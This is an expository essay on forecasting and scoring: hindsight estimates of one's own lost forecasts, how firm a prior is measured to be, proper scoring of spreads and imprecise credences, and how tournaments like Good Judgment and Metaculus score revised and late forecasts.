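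### Estimating one's own earlier opinion

Hedden's argument is mainly about what the evidence supported, but he notes that it extends to what someone believed, since people's beliefs roughly follow their evidence. In *Only fools avoid hindsight bias*, Dorst applies the argument to a person's own past beliefs.

Dorst gives the example of a stranger estimating how likely Dorst's brother thinks it is that Dorst likes broccoli. The stranger might guess 60%. If Dorst then reveals that he does like it, the stranger's guess should go up, perhaps to 80% or 90%, because a brother may well have known. Dorst claims that we should reason in the same way about our own earlier opinion if we are unsure exactly what it was and we trust it, meaning that we expect it to have been higher for things that turned out true.

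The size of the shift takes a few lines to derive. Let X be the person's earlier probability for an event e, which she now has to estimate. Let T be 1 if e happened and 0 if it didn't, and let c be the probability she gives e just before she learns the outcome. E stands for an average over the possibilities, weighted by how probable she thinks they are. Learning that e happened removes every possibility in which T is 0 and scales up the rest by dividing by c, so

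E(X | e) = E(X × T) / c.

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For X and T it is

Cov(X, T) = E(X × T) − c × E(X).

Dividing the second line by c and substituting the first gives

E(X | e) − E(X) = Cov(X, T) / c.

In Dorst's notation X is P(e), so the rise in the estimate, E(P(e) | e) − E(P(e)), equals the covariance of P(e) with whether e is true, divided by the probability of e. The rise is positive exactly when the covariance is positive, which is what Dorst means by trust. If she knows her earlier opinion, X is a fixed number, so the covariance and the rise are both zero.

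Suppose Mara forecast whether Daniel would be on time for another dinner last spring, but lost her note of the forecast. She remembers giving a probability of either 40% or 80%, and thinks the two are equally likely. She also trusts her forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that Daniel is on time for 40% of the dinners to which she gives 40% and for 80% of those to which she gives 80%.

Before anyone reminds her what happened, her best estimate of the lost number is 60%, and she gives Daniel a 60% chance of having been on time. If she learns that he was on time, an opinion of 80% becomes twice as likely as one of 40%, and her estimate rises to 66.7%. If she learns that he was late, 40% becomes three times as likely as 80%, and her estimate falls to 50%. The formula gives the same changes. The covariance is 0.04, which divided by 0.6 gives a rise of 6.7 points if he was on time, and divided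 by 0.4 gives a fall of 10 points if he was late.

### Why the estimate must stay out of the score

If Mara's opinions are calibrated, her 66.7% isn't inflated, because the opinions she held before Daniel's punctual evenings do average 66.7%. Those she held before his late evenings average 50%. Using the outcome also helps her guess the lost number slightly more accurately, reducing her typical error (the root of the average squared error) from 20 percentage points to about 18.

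But if a judge puts these estimates into the Brier formula, Mara's expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.167, even though her forecasts are no better than before. The table compares this score with the one the lost notes would have received, assuming Daniel is on time for 60% of such dinners.

| Number that the judge grades | Average Brier score if Daniel is on time | If he is late | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
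| Mara's estimate without the outcome (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Her estimate with the outcome (66.7% or 50%) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| The lost notes, if her opinions were calibrated | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| The lost notes, if her opinions had nothing to do with when he arrived | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Mara's hindsight estimate scores better than her notes would have, even if she had been calibrated. A calibrated Mara would sometimes have written 40% on an evening when Daniel was punctual, or 80% when he was late, and the squared penalty for such misses is large. A middling estimate avoids the worst of them. The log score, where higher is better, gives the same ranking: −0.97 bits for 60%, −0.85 for calibrated notes and −0.75 for the hindsight estimate.

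The last row shows a more serious problem for the judge, who can't use the hindsight score to tell a good forecaster from a bad one who thinks she is good. Suppose Mara's trust in herself is misplaced and she said 40% or 80% according to her mood. Her notes would then have scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Her hindsight estimate would still score 0.167, because she computes it from the outcome and her trust in herself, neither of which depends on how good her forecasts were.

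Proper scoring rules don't help here, because they reward honesty only when the forecaster has to report before the outcome is known. Once Mara knows that Daniel was punctual, she would get the best score by saying she remembers being 100% sure he would be.

A historian who wants to know what Mara thought can therefore use the outcome as a clue, but a scorer can't, because he will score his estimate of her forecast against that same outcome. This is another reason to keep the outcome from raters who reconstruct an unrecorded forecast, even if knowing it would make their reconstruction more accurate.

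### The objections and Dorst's replies

Some readers complained that Dorst had changed the question. One imagined asking someone in 2022 who would be the next American president, and later asking what they had predicted. The correct answer to the second question is whatever the person said in 2022, regardless of what they have learned since. Another reader pointed out that even a person who is unsure of her underlying opinion knows exactly what number she gave.

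A ban on using later information is right when the forecaster has a record or a clear memory of the forecast, and Dorst's formula gives a shift of zero in that case. But the ban is too strict for someone who has forgotten. If Mara finds an old email in which she called Daniel hopeless, she can reasonably use it to work out what she said at the dinner, even though she found it afterwards. The outcome is also evidence of what she said, though usually weaker than the email.

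Dorst asked his critics which step they rejected, since the shift follows from conditioning and from trust in one's own judgment. He said the usual way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that people know exactly what they thought, which he calls a radical idealization. In the post, he says that someone with no uncertainty about what her opinion is would have to bet her life that the number she names isn't off by 0.0001 percentage points.

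Mara would refuse that bet whether she had a precise opinion that she couldn't quite read off or an opinion of only roughly 60%, with nothing more precise to find. Her refusal therefore doesn't answer the reader who saw no hidden figure behind an honest forecast. That reader did allow that after a great surprise we may re-examine our old reasoning and find that we misjudged the evidence. On his view, this changes the probability we now think the old evidence supported, but not the answer we gave. Hedden says something close to this about evidential support. The case of the lost note doesn't require a hidden opinion, since 40% and 80% can be the two numbers that Mara might have written down.

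The most important objection for scoring is that the practice makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. One reader wrote that it will nearly always credit them with a higher probability for what happened than they gave. Dorst answered that the shift leads to an overestimate only if the first estimate was accurate. If Mara's underlying opinion was 70% and she could only guess that it was 60%, shifting to 65% brings her estimate closer to her underlying opinion.

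To argue that such gaps are bound to occur, he cited a theorem by the economist Dov Samet. Samet's *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities* (2000) examines people's estimates of their own estimates. Suppose John estimates that his neighbour is 75. If he is certain what his estimate is, his estimate of it should also be 75. Samet proves that if a person's estimates of her estimates match those estimates for every quantity, she is certain that she knows her own beliefs. So someone who isn't certain of this must have a mismatch for at least one quantity. The first section described such a mismatch in Dorst's model of a person whose evidence supports 70% but whose candidates for what it supports average 67.5%.

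Dorst put the result more strongly, saying that anyone who is uncertain about her own probabilities must have a mismatch for some event. Samet allows an exception, since a person can be wrongly certain that she knows her own beliefs without having any mismatch. His theorem also doesn't establish that the mismatch concerns the event a judge wants to score, or which way it goes. If Mara's opinion was 50% and she guessed 60%, a shift to 65% moves her estimate further from her old opinion. But Dorst has shown that a hindsight shift need not make an estimate of the old opinion worse. The flattering score is a separate problem, because in the example of the lost note Mara's estimates are right on average and her score is still too good.

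### Whether psychologists had already allowed for this

Hedden calls the condemnation of hindsight a "fallacy fallacy", the mistake of seeing a fallacy where there is none. Gerken replied in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) that psychologists don't generally make this mistake. He restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that researchers have often recognised them, used them in explanations, and designed and interpreted experiments with them in mind. He thinks there is ample evidence for both hindsight bias and outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result.

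Some of the designs support him, including the two experiments Fischhoff added because his first students might have learned legitimately from the ending. Students who guess what uninformed people answered may still use the ending, as the stranger does when he guesses what Dorst's brother thinks. But students who try to answer as if they had never read the ending, and can't, are failing at the task Fischhoff set.

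Other attempts to prove a bias are less conclusive. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń described a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river. This year she renovates their kitchens instead of paying for flood barriers. One group read that the river stayed low, and another that a flood killed a worker and his two children. The second group thought a flood had been objectively more probable, by 0.66 standard deviations.

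To find out whether this was a mistake by people's own standards, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 other participants both versions side by side, with a different farmer in each. About 80% gave both farmers the same probability of a flood, to within 5 points. The researchers concluded that people don't think the outcome should affect the probability, and that the difference between the separate groups was therefore a bias.

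Kneer and Skoczeń expected the side-by-side result, but someone who followed Hedden's second argument would also give a flood the same probability for both farmers. They had the same evidence, so it supported the same probability for each. A reader who knows both outcomes has one clue that this probability was higher and one that it was lower, while a reader who sees only the flood has just the first clue.

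### Telling a reasonable shift from a biased one

Cases are easiest when there is a record. If Mara wrote down 60%, or clearly remembers saying it, and now claims to have said 70%, she has made a mistake, though she may still revise her view of what the diary supported. Kneer and Skoczeń had 175 participants rate the probability of the flood before they read the ending and again afterwards. The second ratings still differed by 0.57 standard deviations depending on the ending. The participants had to say how likely the flood had been, not what they had answered the first time, so their first ratings don't prove the second ones wrong.

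For questions about evidence, a better check is whether the judge knew the objective odds. Someone who knows that a coin is fair learns nothing about its chances from one toss. Both Hedden's second argument and Dorst's therefore imply that the shift should disappear when the odds are clear, and that a shift that persists is a bias. In another of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, participants also read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The difference between the two endings fell to 0.10 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Kneer and Skoczeń present this as a way to remove a bias, while Dorst cites evidence of this kind to support his view that the shift is rational, so the result doesn't settle their dispute. More than half of the participants still gave a probability above 5%, so some of them may not have noticed or believed the expert's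 figure.

When there is no record and the odds are unknown, the judge can ask whether the shift is too large. Hedden accepts that people may shift further than the outcome warrants, or shift because they want to feel better about themselves. Dorst's formula gives a limit on how large a reasonable shift can be. For someone who trusts her old opinions to be calibrated, the covariance in the formula equals the variance of the probabilities she thinks she might have held, so a large shift is reasonable only if those probabilities are far apart.

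Roese and Vohs give the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of becoming president, and who concluded after his victory that the chance in August had been at least 80%. If she is estimating her own old opinion, a rise from 60% to 80% requires her to be as unsure of it as someone who thinks it was equally likely to have been 25% or 95%. Few people who follow an election are that unsure of what they thought. Dorst's example, a rise from 60% to 70%, still requires a lot of uncertainty, roughly that of someone who thinks 35% and 85% are equally likely.

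The same calculation gives a more favorable result for Fischhoff's students. If a typical student thought the passage about the Gurkhas was equally likely to support a 6% or a 62% chance of a British victory, the whole rise from 34% to 57% would be reasonable. That is a wide range, but the students had read only 150 words about a war they had never heard of.

A shift can also be unreasonable because it is lopsided. The rise when the event happens, multiplied by the probability that it happens, should equal the fall when it doesn't happen, multiplied by the probability that it doesn't. At 50%, the rise and the fall should therefore be the same size. In the Nixon study, remembered forecasts that had started at 50% rose by about 23 points for events the students thought had happened and fell by only about 11 for the others. The study had no group that recalled its forecasts without learning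 the outcomes, so we can't attribute the whole imbalance to hindsight.

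## Finding out how firm the prior was

How far Mara should move from 60% after seeing new evidence depends on how much she knew when she said 60%. A judge who has only that number can't tell whether a small revision reflects knowledge or stubbornness. The judge also needs to ask how firm her prior was, and Mara needs a reason to answer honestly.

### Sixty percent from ten dinners or from a hundred

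Mara and Omar both give a 60% chance that a new guest, Lena, will be on time for dinner. Mara has met her a few times, while Omar has shared an office with her for years. Both think Lena has a fixed but unknown chance of being on time, and that whether she is on time one evening doesn't affect the next.

Statisticians often describe an opinion about an unknown chance with a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, work like counts of past successes and failures. The weight on a possible chance x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1), and the forecast for the next occasion is the average, a/(a + b). Conditioning on a success adds 1 to a, and on a failure adds 1 to b. Suppose Mara's opinion is Beta(6,4) and Omar's is Beta(60,40).

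| | Mara, Beta(6,4) | Omar, Beta(60,40) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the first dinner | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast for the second if Lena was on time | 7/11 = 63.6% | 61/101 = 60.4% |
| Forecast for the second if she was late | 6/11 = 54.5% | 60/101 = 59.4% |

All four revisions are correct. Omar would be ignoring most of what he knew about Lena if he moved to 63.6% after one punctual evening, and Mara would be overstating how well she knows Lena if she moved only to 60.4%, as though she knew her as well as Omar does.

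Omar's forecast is the more resilient of the two. In 1977 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed measuring resilience as 1 minus the largest change that any one possible piece of evidence would make to the probability. If the only thing to learn is whether Lena was on time at one dinner, the larger change comes from her being late. That would move Mara's forecast by 5.5 percentage points and Omar's by 0.6, so their resiliences are 0.945 and 0.994.

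The answer depends on which evidence is on the list. Suppose Lena texts "Leaving now", and both forecasters think the message is four times as likely if she will be on time as if she will be late. Both then move to 86%. Omar's extensive knowledge of Lena's habits doesn't make the message any less informative about tonight. A forecaster's prior can therefore be firm against one kind of evidence and not another, so a judge who asks how firm it was has to specify the kind of evidence.

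### How far one striking event should move a forecast

In *Against learning from dramatic events*, Scott Alexander argues that a shocking event should hardly change the beliefs of someone whose prior was sound. His main example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He imagines someone initially split evenly between two theories. Under the first, the chance that a laboratory leak causes a pandemic in any given decade is 33%, and under the second it is 10%. Her forecast for a decade is therefore about 21%. If she learns that COVID was a leak, the first theory becomes about three times as probable as the second, and her forecast for the next decade rises to 27.5%. If she learns that it wasn't, her forecast falls to 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so Alexander thinks the origin of COVID matters little for that decision.

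He says the same about the attacks of 11 September 2001. An analyst could have plotted the sizes of earlier terrorist attacks, concluded that an enormous one would come perhaps once in fifty years, and set the counter-terrorism budget to match. The attack would then have fit the analyst's forecast, and the budget could have stayed the same.

The arithmetic is right, but it requires a firm prior. A forecast of 21% that rises to 27.5% after one leak is about as firm as a Beta prior worth 12 observations. Each observation here is a decade, and nobody has observed twelve decades of modern virus research. Someone evenly split between a 1% chance and a 41% chance would also start at 21%, but her forecast should rise to 40% after one leak and fall to 16% after a decade without one. Many people had never estimated how often laboratories leak, or had assumed that scientists were too careful to let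 it happen, so a confirmed leak should change their minds a great deal.

Alexander allows for some of this. He accepts a large update when the event had seemed nearly impossible, when it exposes a flaw in the model behind the forecast, or when someone learns from it how a particular thing works, as when a spouse cheats at the first opportunity. His advice is most convincing where people can count cases. For example, more than a hundred mass shootings are on record, so people learn almost nothing from one more about who commits them.

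After the event, though, forecasters can defend a small update by saying their prior was firm, or a large one by saying it was weak. A judge can check these claims only if the forecasters recorded beforehand how firm their priors were.

### Why one outcome can't reward honesty about firmness

The examples of the bag and the brother showed why one yes-or-no outcome can't reward an honest report of a spread. To put this in symbols, let S(R, yes) and S(R, no) be the scores that a formula gives to a report R when Lena is on time and when she is late. A forecaster whose opinion averages m expects to score

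m × S(R, yes) + (1 − m) × S(R, no).

Suppose that forecasters care only about their expected score and that the score depends only on the report and one outcome. Since m is 0.6 for both Mara and Omar, whatever report is best for her is also best for him. No formula of this kind is strictly proper, which would require an honest report to have a better expected score than every other report.

Bengs and colleagues go further and claim that two families of formulas contain no proper score, meaning one under which an honest report never does worse than another. In the first family, the score changes almost continuously with the report, and a report does better on an answer exactly when its average probability for that answer is higher. Formulas in the second family sometimes reverse that order, for instance by penalising narrow spreads, and meet a further condition that usually holds when all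 mistakes are penalised about equally. The claim about the first family is too strong as printed. A judge could give Mara the Brier score of her reported spread's average. For yes-or-no questions, this formula belongs to the first family and is proper, though it gives her no reason to report her own spread rather than Omar's. The weaker claim, that no formula of this kind is strictly proper, follows from the algebra above.

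Bengs and colleagues blame a mismatch between what the forecaster reports and what the judge observes. A spread is an opinion about a probability, but the judge sees only a yes or a no. Testing the spread would require observations of the probability, which don't exist. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) draws the same conclusion for machine learning, where developers usually train and grade a model by its average loss. It says this kind of uncertainty can't be "priced in".

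Some forecasters won't give weights to the candidate probabilities. If Mara says "between 50% and 70%" and has no view about which values in the range are more likely, philosophers call her opinion imprecise. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no score for such ranges can be strictly proper, continuous and real-valued at once. A score is continuous if a small change in the report changes the score only slightly, and real-valued if it is a single ordinary number.

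The Brier score, where lower is better, shows why. Suppose a formula gives exact forecasts their usual Brier scores and gives the range from 50% to 70% a score of 0.16 if Lena is on time, the same as an exact 60%. The judge must also choose the range's score if she is late, when an exact 60% gets 0.36. If the range gets less than 0.36, someone who believes exactly 60% does better by dishonestly reporting the range. If it gets 0.36 or more, a forecaster who holds the range can report 60% instead and never do worse. Changing the 0.16 doesn't help, because for any score between 0 and 1, some exact forecast gets that score when Lena is on time.

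In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the philosopher Jim Joyce can't keep two of his views together. One is that beliefs are rational or irrational because of how close they are to the truth. The other is that a set of probabilities represents belief better than a single probability does.

Someone who uses a forecast given as a range of probabilities needs a rule for turning it into a decision, such as planning for the lowest probability. A more recent response, *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), argues that forecasters will report their ranges honestly only if this person shares the rule with them. That may suit an adviser with one client, but a public tournament has many readers, who may use different rules.

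Checking a forecaster's calibration over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all the cases where it reports the same spread of probabilities, the event happens as often as the average of that spread. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. For example, a model's 60% forecasts might come true 50% of the time when it reports a wide spread and 70% of the time when it reports a narrow one. If the two kinds are equally common, the model passes the ordinary test but fails Hoarau's.

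But the stricter test doesn't check whether the spreads are the right width. Hoarau proves that when a model passes, its spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what its average gives. He also restates the test as requiring the variance a model reports to equal the average squared distance from the observed frequency to the candidate probabilities. The two are equal whenever the average is right, however wide the spread. If guests like Lena are on time for 60% of dinners, Mara and Omar both pass, although Mara's spread has nine times the variance of Omar's.

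### Scoring several outcomes together

The judge can learn more about how firm the prior was by asking about two dinners at once. If Lena's chance of being on time is x, her chance of being on time for both is x². Averaging x² over a forecaster's spread gives the square of the mean plus the variance, so for a given mean, a wider spread makes it more probable that she is on time for both.

| Probability that Lena is | Mara | Omar |
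|---|---|---|
| On time for both dinners | 38.2% | 36.2% |
| On time for exactly one | 43.6% | 47.5% |
| Late for both | 18.2% | 16.2% |

The judge will observe the outcomes of these forecasts, so an ordinary proper score works. The log score, where higher is better, shows how the forecasts relate to revision. The probability of two successes is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so the log score for both is the sum of the scores for the initial and revised forecasts. If Lena is on time twice, Mara gets −0.74 bits for her initial 60% and −0.65 for her revised 63.6%, which is −1.39 in total. Omar gets −1.46. Mara scores better than Omar when the two evenings turn out the same way and worse when they differ.

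With only two dinners, Mara has little incentive to be honest. If she reported Omar's probabilities instead of her own, she would expect to lose only about 0.005 bits. A longer series gives her a much stronger incentive. Suppose the judge asks for the probability of each possible number of punctual evenings out of the next twenty. Mara gives a 12% chance to seven or fewer, and Omar gives 3%. If she reported his distribution, she would expect to lose 0.38 bits, about eighty times as much. A long series also reveals more about the shape of an opinion than its mean and variance, which are all that two dinners reveal.

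*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024) applies the same idea to machine learning. It trains a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, and shows it the first answer when it predicts the second. If the model already predicts accurately how the answers vary, seeing the first one doesn't help. If it does help, the size of the improvement measures how much information the model lacked, just as Mara's 3.6-point revision shows that she knows Lena less well than Omar does. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz et al., 2024) uses several independent answers per question to test higher-order calibration, which means that across all the cases where a model reports the same spread of chances, the true chances are spread out in that way. A single answer per question can't provide this check on width.

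The judge can infer how firm Omar's prior is from his joint probabilities only if the dinners are related solely through Lena's unknown chance of being late. If a rail strike might delay her on both evenings, Omar could give a high probability to two late arrivals while knowing her habits perfectly. His joint forecast would still get a fair score, but the judge would be wrong to conclude that his prior was weak. Joint scoring also doesn't help with a forecaster who gives only ranges, because she will give a range for the joint probability too, and the theorem of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane applies again.

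Many important events also happen only once, with no equivalent of the second dinner. The judge can then pair the event with a piece of evidence that may arrive before it. In the example of Daniel's text, Mara gave a 48% chance that he would send a message by half past six and arrive by seven, and an 8% chance that he would send one by then but arrive late. The judge can calculate from these two numbers that, if she receives the message, her probability that he will arrive by seven should be 86%.

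### Uncertainty about the spread

Once a forecaster has reported a spread, someone can ask how sure she is of it, and then how sure she is of that answer. The statistician Leonard Savage worried in 1954 that allowing probabilities of probabilities would lead to an endless hierarchy of them. The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts that uncertainty can arise at every level, but his models use the same kind of probability for all of them. They contain a set of possible situations, a probability for each, and a description of what the person's evidence would be in it. "The evidence supports 70%" is then true in some situations and false in others, so it has a probability, just as "it will rain" does. So does any claim about that probability, and so on.

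Extra levels of uncertainty don't prevent scoring, because the forecaster can average over them. Suppose Mara can't decide whether her opinion about Lena is Beta(6,4) or Beta(60,40), and thinks each is equally likely to be right. Her probability for two punctual dinners is the average of 38.2% and 36.2%, which is 37.2%. Dividing this by 60%, her probability for one punctual dinner, gives the forecast she should make after one punctual evening, 62%. If she is also unsure about the equal weights, she averages again. With any number of levels, she ends up with one probability for each combination of outcomes, which the judge can score.

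### Three ways to ask

A judge could ask Mara for a range, the number of observations her prior is worth, or the revisions she expects to make.

| Question | Mara | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| What range has a 90% chance of containing Lena's long-run rate? | 34% to 83% | 52% to 68% |
| How many dinners is your 60% worth? | 10 | 100 |
| What will you say after one punctual evening? | 63.6% | 60.4% |
| What will you say after one late evening? | 54.5% | 59.4% |

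A range is the most familiar answer, but it's often unclear what the range describes. "Between 50% and 70%" might refer to Lena's long-run rate, to what a better forecaster would say, or to what Mara would say after an hour with Lena's calendar. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends leaving out changes of mind unrelated to evidence. For example, a forecaster shouldn't widen her range because of a 1% chance that a brain injury will ruin her judgment.

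A proper score exists if the range is for something the judge will later observe, such as the share of the next twenty dinners for which Lena is on time. For a 90% range, Gneiting and Raftery give a penalty equal to its width plus twenty times any distance by which the result falls outside it. Mara would need a wider range for this share than for the long-run rate, because luck also affects how many of the twenty dinners Lena is on time for.

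Rounding a probability is a poor substitute for giving a range. If Mara thinks the probability is 63.6% but says "about 60%" because she isn't sure, her listener gets a slightly worse forecast and still doesn't know how unsure she is.

An equivalent number of observations is easier to use. A judge who knows that Mara's 60% is worth ten dinners can calculate what she should say after any number of further ones. But the calculation assumes a Beta distribution, and not every opinion has that form. The forecaster who was evenly split between a 1% and a 41% chance of a leak per decade should go to 40% after one leak and only to 41% after a second, because the first leak makes her almost certain that the chance is 41%. A forecaster with a Beta distribution who also went from 21% to 40% after the first leak would go to 52% after the second. Asking for an equivalent number also makes little sense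 when an event has no obvious counterpart to a dinner, and few people could say how many treaties their forecast of a particular treaty is worth.

Asking forecasters in advance how they would revise their forecasts avoids both problems. A forecaster who gives the treaty a 60% chance can say that she would go to 75% if the foreign ministers met by March and to 50% if they didn't. The judge doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of her opinion, and can compare her actual revision in March with the one she stated. The judge can also check whether her answers are consistent. By the martingale property, 75% and 50% fit her 60% only if she thinks a meeting is 40% likely. If she says it is 80% likely, her numbers are inconsistent, and she can correct them before any evidence arrives.

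The drawback is that someone has to think of the evidence in advance. A forecaster can prepare for a meeting of ministers or a late train, but a long list of possible developments takes time to write and still leaves things out. For a question that stays open for months, it makes sense to ask how the forecaster would revise after each of the two or three developments most likely to matter, and to ask for a rough range to cover the rest. If one of the ministers resigns and nobody listed that, the judge has only the rough range to go on.

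## Scoring a series of revised forecasts

A forecaster who revises gives the judge several probabilities to score. If each is about a different event, such as one guest's arrival and then another's, the judge can add up their log scores. If they are all about the same event, adding the scores would count one outcome many times, so forecasting platforms usually average the scores over time.

### Different events, one after another

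Mara has invited Priya and Sam, who will drive through the same traffic. She gives a 50% chance that Priya will be on time. She gives Sam an 80% chance if Priya is on time and 40% if she isn't, which makes 60% overall. Priya arrives on time, so Mara raises her forecast for Sam to 80%. Sam is also on time.

Mara's log scores, where higher is better, are −1 bit for Priya and −0.32 bits for Sam, which add up to −1.32 bits. Before either guest arrived, she gave a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% to both being on time, and log₂ 0.4 is also −1.32. As with Lena's two dinners, the log score of the joint forecast is the sum of the scores of the forecasts made one at a time, and this holds for any number of events. If Mara revises by conditioning, a judge who scores each forecast just before its event is grading her whole prior, including her beliefs about how the events were connected.

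Revising a forecast doesn't erase an early miss. If Mara had given Priya only a 5% chance, she would have lost 4.32 bits when Priya arrived, and no later forecast about Sam could recover them. With her actual forecasts, a judge who scored her original 60% for Sam instead of her revised 80% would penalise her a second time for expecting heavy traffic, giving her −1.74 bits in total. She would also get −1.74 bits if she ignored Priya's arrival and stayed at 60%, so in this case failing to revise would lower her score by 0.42 bits.

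The statistician Philip Dawid developed this way of judging forecasters in 1984 and called it prequential. He argued that the assessment should depend only on the forecasts a person actually made and on what happened, so the judge doesn't need to know that Mara would have given Sam 40% if Priya had been late.

Unlike the total log score, the total Brier score, where lower is better, can depend on the order in which outcomes are learned. Mara's Brier scores are 0.25 for Priya and 0.04 for Sam, or 0.29 in total. If Sam had arrived first, Mara would have given him 60% and then raised Priya to 67%, for a total of 0.27, even though her initial beliefs and the outcomes would have been the same. Her log scores total −1.32 in either order.

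### One event, many forecasts

Mara's forecasts of 60% and 86% were both about whether Daniel would arrive by seven. Adding their scores doesn't give the score of any joint forecast, and under the log score, someone who made ten forecasts would receive ten penalties, while someone who made only one would receive one.

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the American intelligence tournament described earlier, instead averaged scores over days, using a procedure that Atanasov and colleagues describe. Each forecaster got a Brier score for every day, and the project carried a forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. Carrying forecasts forward mattered a great deal because the average forecaster made only two forecasts on a question, and half the questions lasted 81 days or more. For the days before someone's first forecast, the project used the average score of the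 other forecasters in the same experimental group. Anyone who skipped a question got that group's average for the entire question, but the researchers left these scores out of their analysis.

The project's Brier scores ran from 0 to 2, so they must be halved to match the ones used here. The researchers estimated that an untrained forecaster with average updating habits would score 0.36, or 0.18 after halving.

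Since people chose which questions to answer, the researchers also standardised the scores within each question. They subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores were. For example, an easy question might have an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while a hard one has an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A forecaster who scores 0.03 on the easy question and 0.20 on the hard one gets −1 on both, because she beat the average by one standard deviation each time.

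Standardised scores are useful for comparing people afterwards, but they are a poor basis for rewards. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing scores by something that depends on the outcome can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. The standard deviation depends on the outcome. If half of a large crowd says 10% and the other half 20%, the standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.085 if the event happens and 0.015 if it doesn't. Improving a Brier score by 0.01 then improves the standardised score almost six times as much if the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the probability is 15% would expect the best standardised score from reporting about 3%.

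### Joining late

Mara and Tom have ten days to forecast whether a closed bridge will be open on a certain date. Mara says 60% for the first five days and 90% from day six. Tom makes no forecast until day six, when he also says 90%. The bridge is open on the date, so Mara's daily Brier scores are 0.16 for the first five days and 0.01 for the other five, an average of 0.085. If only days with a forecast count, Tom's average is 0.01. They agreed on every day when both had a forecast, so Tom's score is better only because he waited.

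The table shows how they would score under several rules if the crowd's typical Brier score were 0.20 on each of the first five days and 0.03 on each day after that.

| Rule | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Average over active days | 0.085 | 0.01 |
| Average over all days, with the crowd's score for missing days | 0.085 | 0.105 |
| Average over all days, with 0.25 for missing days | 0.085 | 0.13 |
| The same, with more weight on later days | 0.051 | 0.075 |
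| Difference from the crowd, times the share of days active | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Forecast standing on day eight | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Time-averaged Baseline score (higher is better) | 56 | 42 |

The Good Judgment Project filled in the crowd's score for missing days. This method puts Tom behind Mara here, but if the crowd had averaged 0.10 over the first five days, Tom would have scored 0.055 and beaten her, even though he made no forecast until day six. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, object that a forecaster can still gain by waiting until she knows more than the average forecaster, because she is credited with the crowd's improving scores in the meantime. They consider filling in the score of a 50% forecast instead, so that anyone who can beat that forecast has a reason to start at once. But when everyone can see that the answer is almost certainly no, a late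 starter gets 0.25 for each missed day, so the score partly measures how early she started.

Schuler and colleagues prefer a version that also gives later days more weight. In its simplest form, day one has a weight of 1, day two a weight of 2, and so on. Forecasting usually gets easier as information arrives, so they regard a late error as stronger evidence of poor foresight than an early one. They compared scoring rules using 414,168 scores from 9,694 people in a four-year geopolitical tournament. They recommend this rule partly because it gave the best scores to "superforecasters", the top 2% selected each season by the Good Judgment Project. This is fairly weak support, because superforecasters were selected for their good Brier scores.

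Someone who has to set a budget a year ahead might want the opposite weights. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* defines a good forecast as one that is accurate and comes earlier than other good forecasts. By that standard, predicting an industry's sales to within 1% a year before the figure is published is better than doing so five days before. Schuler and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that early accuracy without later accuracy is probably luck, which won't last. They may be right about the forecaster's skill, but the budget still depends on the early forecast.

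Another way to handle late entry is to compare each forecast with the crowd's on the same day. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the public site Good Judgment Open subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from the forecaster's, averages the difference over her active days, and multiplies it by the share of possible days on which she was active. Tom gets neither credit nor blame for the days he missed. The site also shows a plain Brier score averaged over active days, which overstates his skill.

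Scoring forecasters against a crowd can reward copying. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that the crowd's average forecast always gets a Brier score at least as good as the average of its members' scores. Anyone who copies that forecast can therefore beat the average score without knowing anything about the question. This doesn't work when forecasters are compared with the median score, as on GJ Open, because on a yes-or-no question someone who copies the median forecast gets the median score.

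Scoring everyone at one fixed date removes the effect of late entry, provided that everyone has a forecast by then. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls this a spot score, which Metaculus takes by default when it first reveals the crowd's forecast. Metaculus considers spot scores suitable for events where everyone forecasts at the same time, but it generally averages scores over time because it wants people to keep their forecasts current. When forecasts are scored can change how skilled the forecasters appear. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the crowd's Brier score in March 2023 was 0.126 when averaged over all times, and lower when only the forecast standing at resolution counted.

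The last row of the table follows Metaculus' current rules. Its Baseline score is 100 × (1 + the log score in bits), so a 50% forecast scores 0 points and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Mara's 60% scores 26 points and her 90% scores 85. Days before the first forecast count as 0, the same as if the forecaster had said 50%, so Tom gets half of 85.

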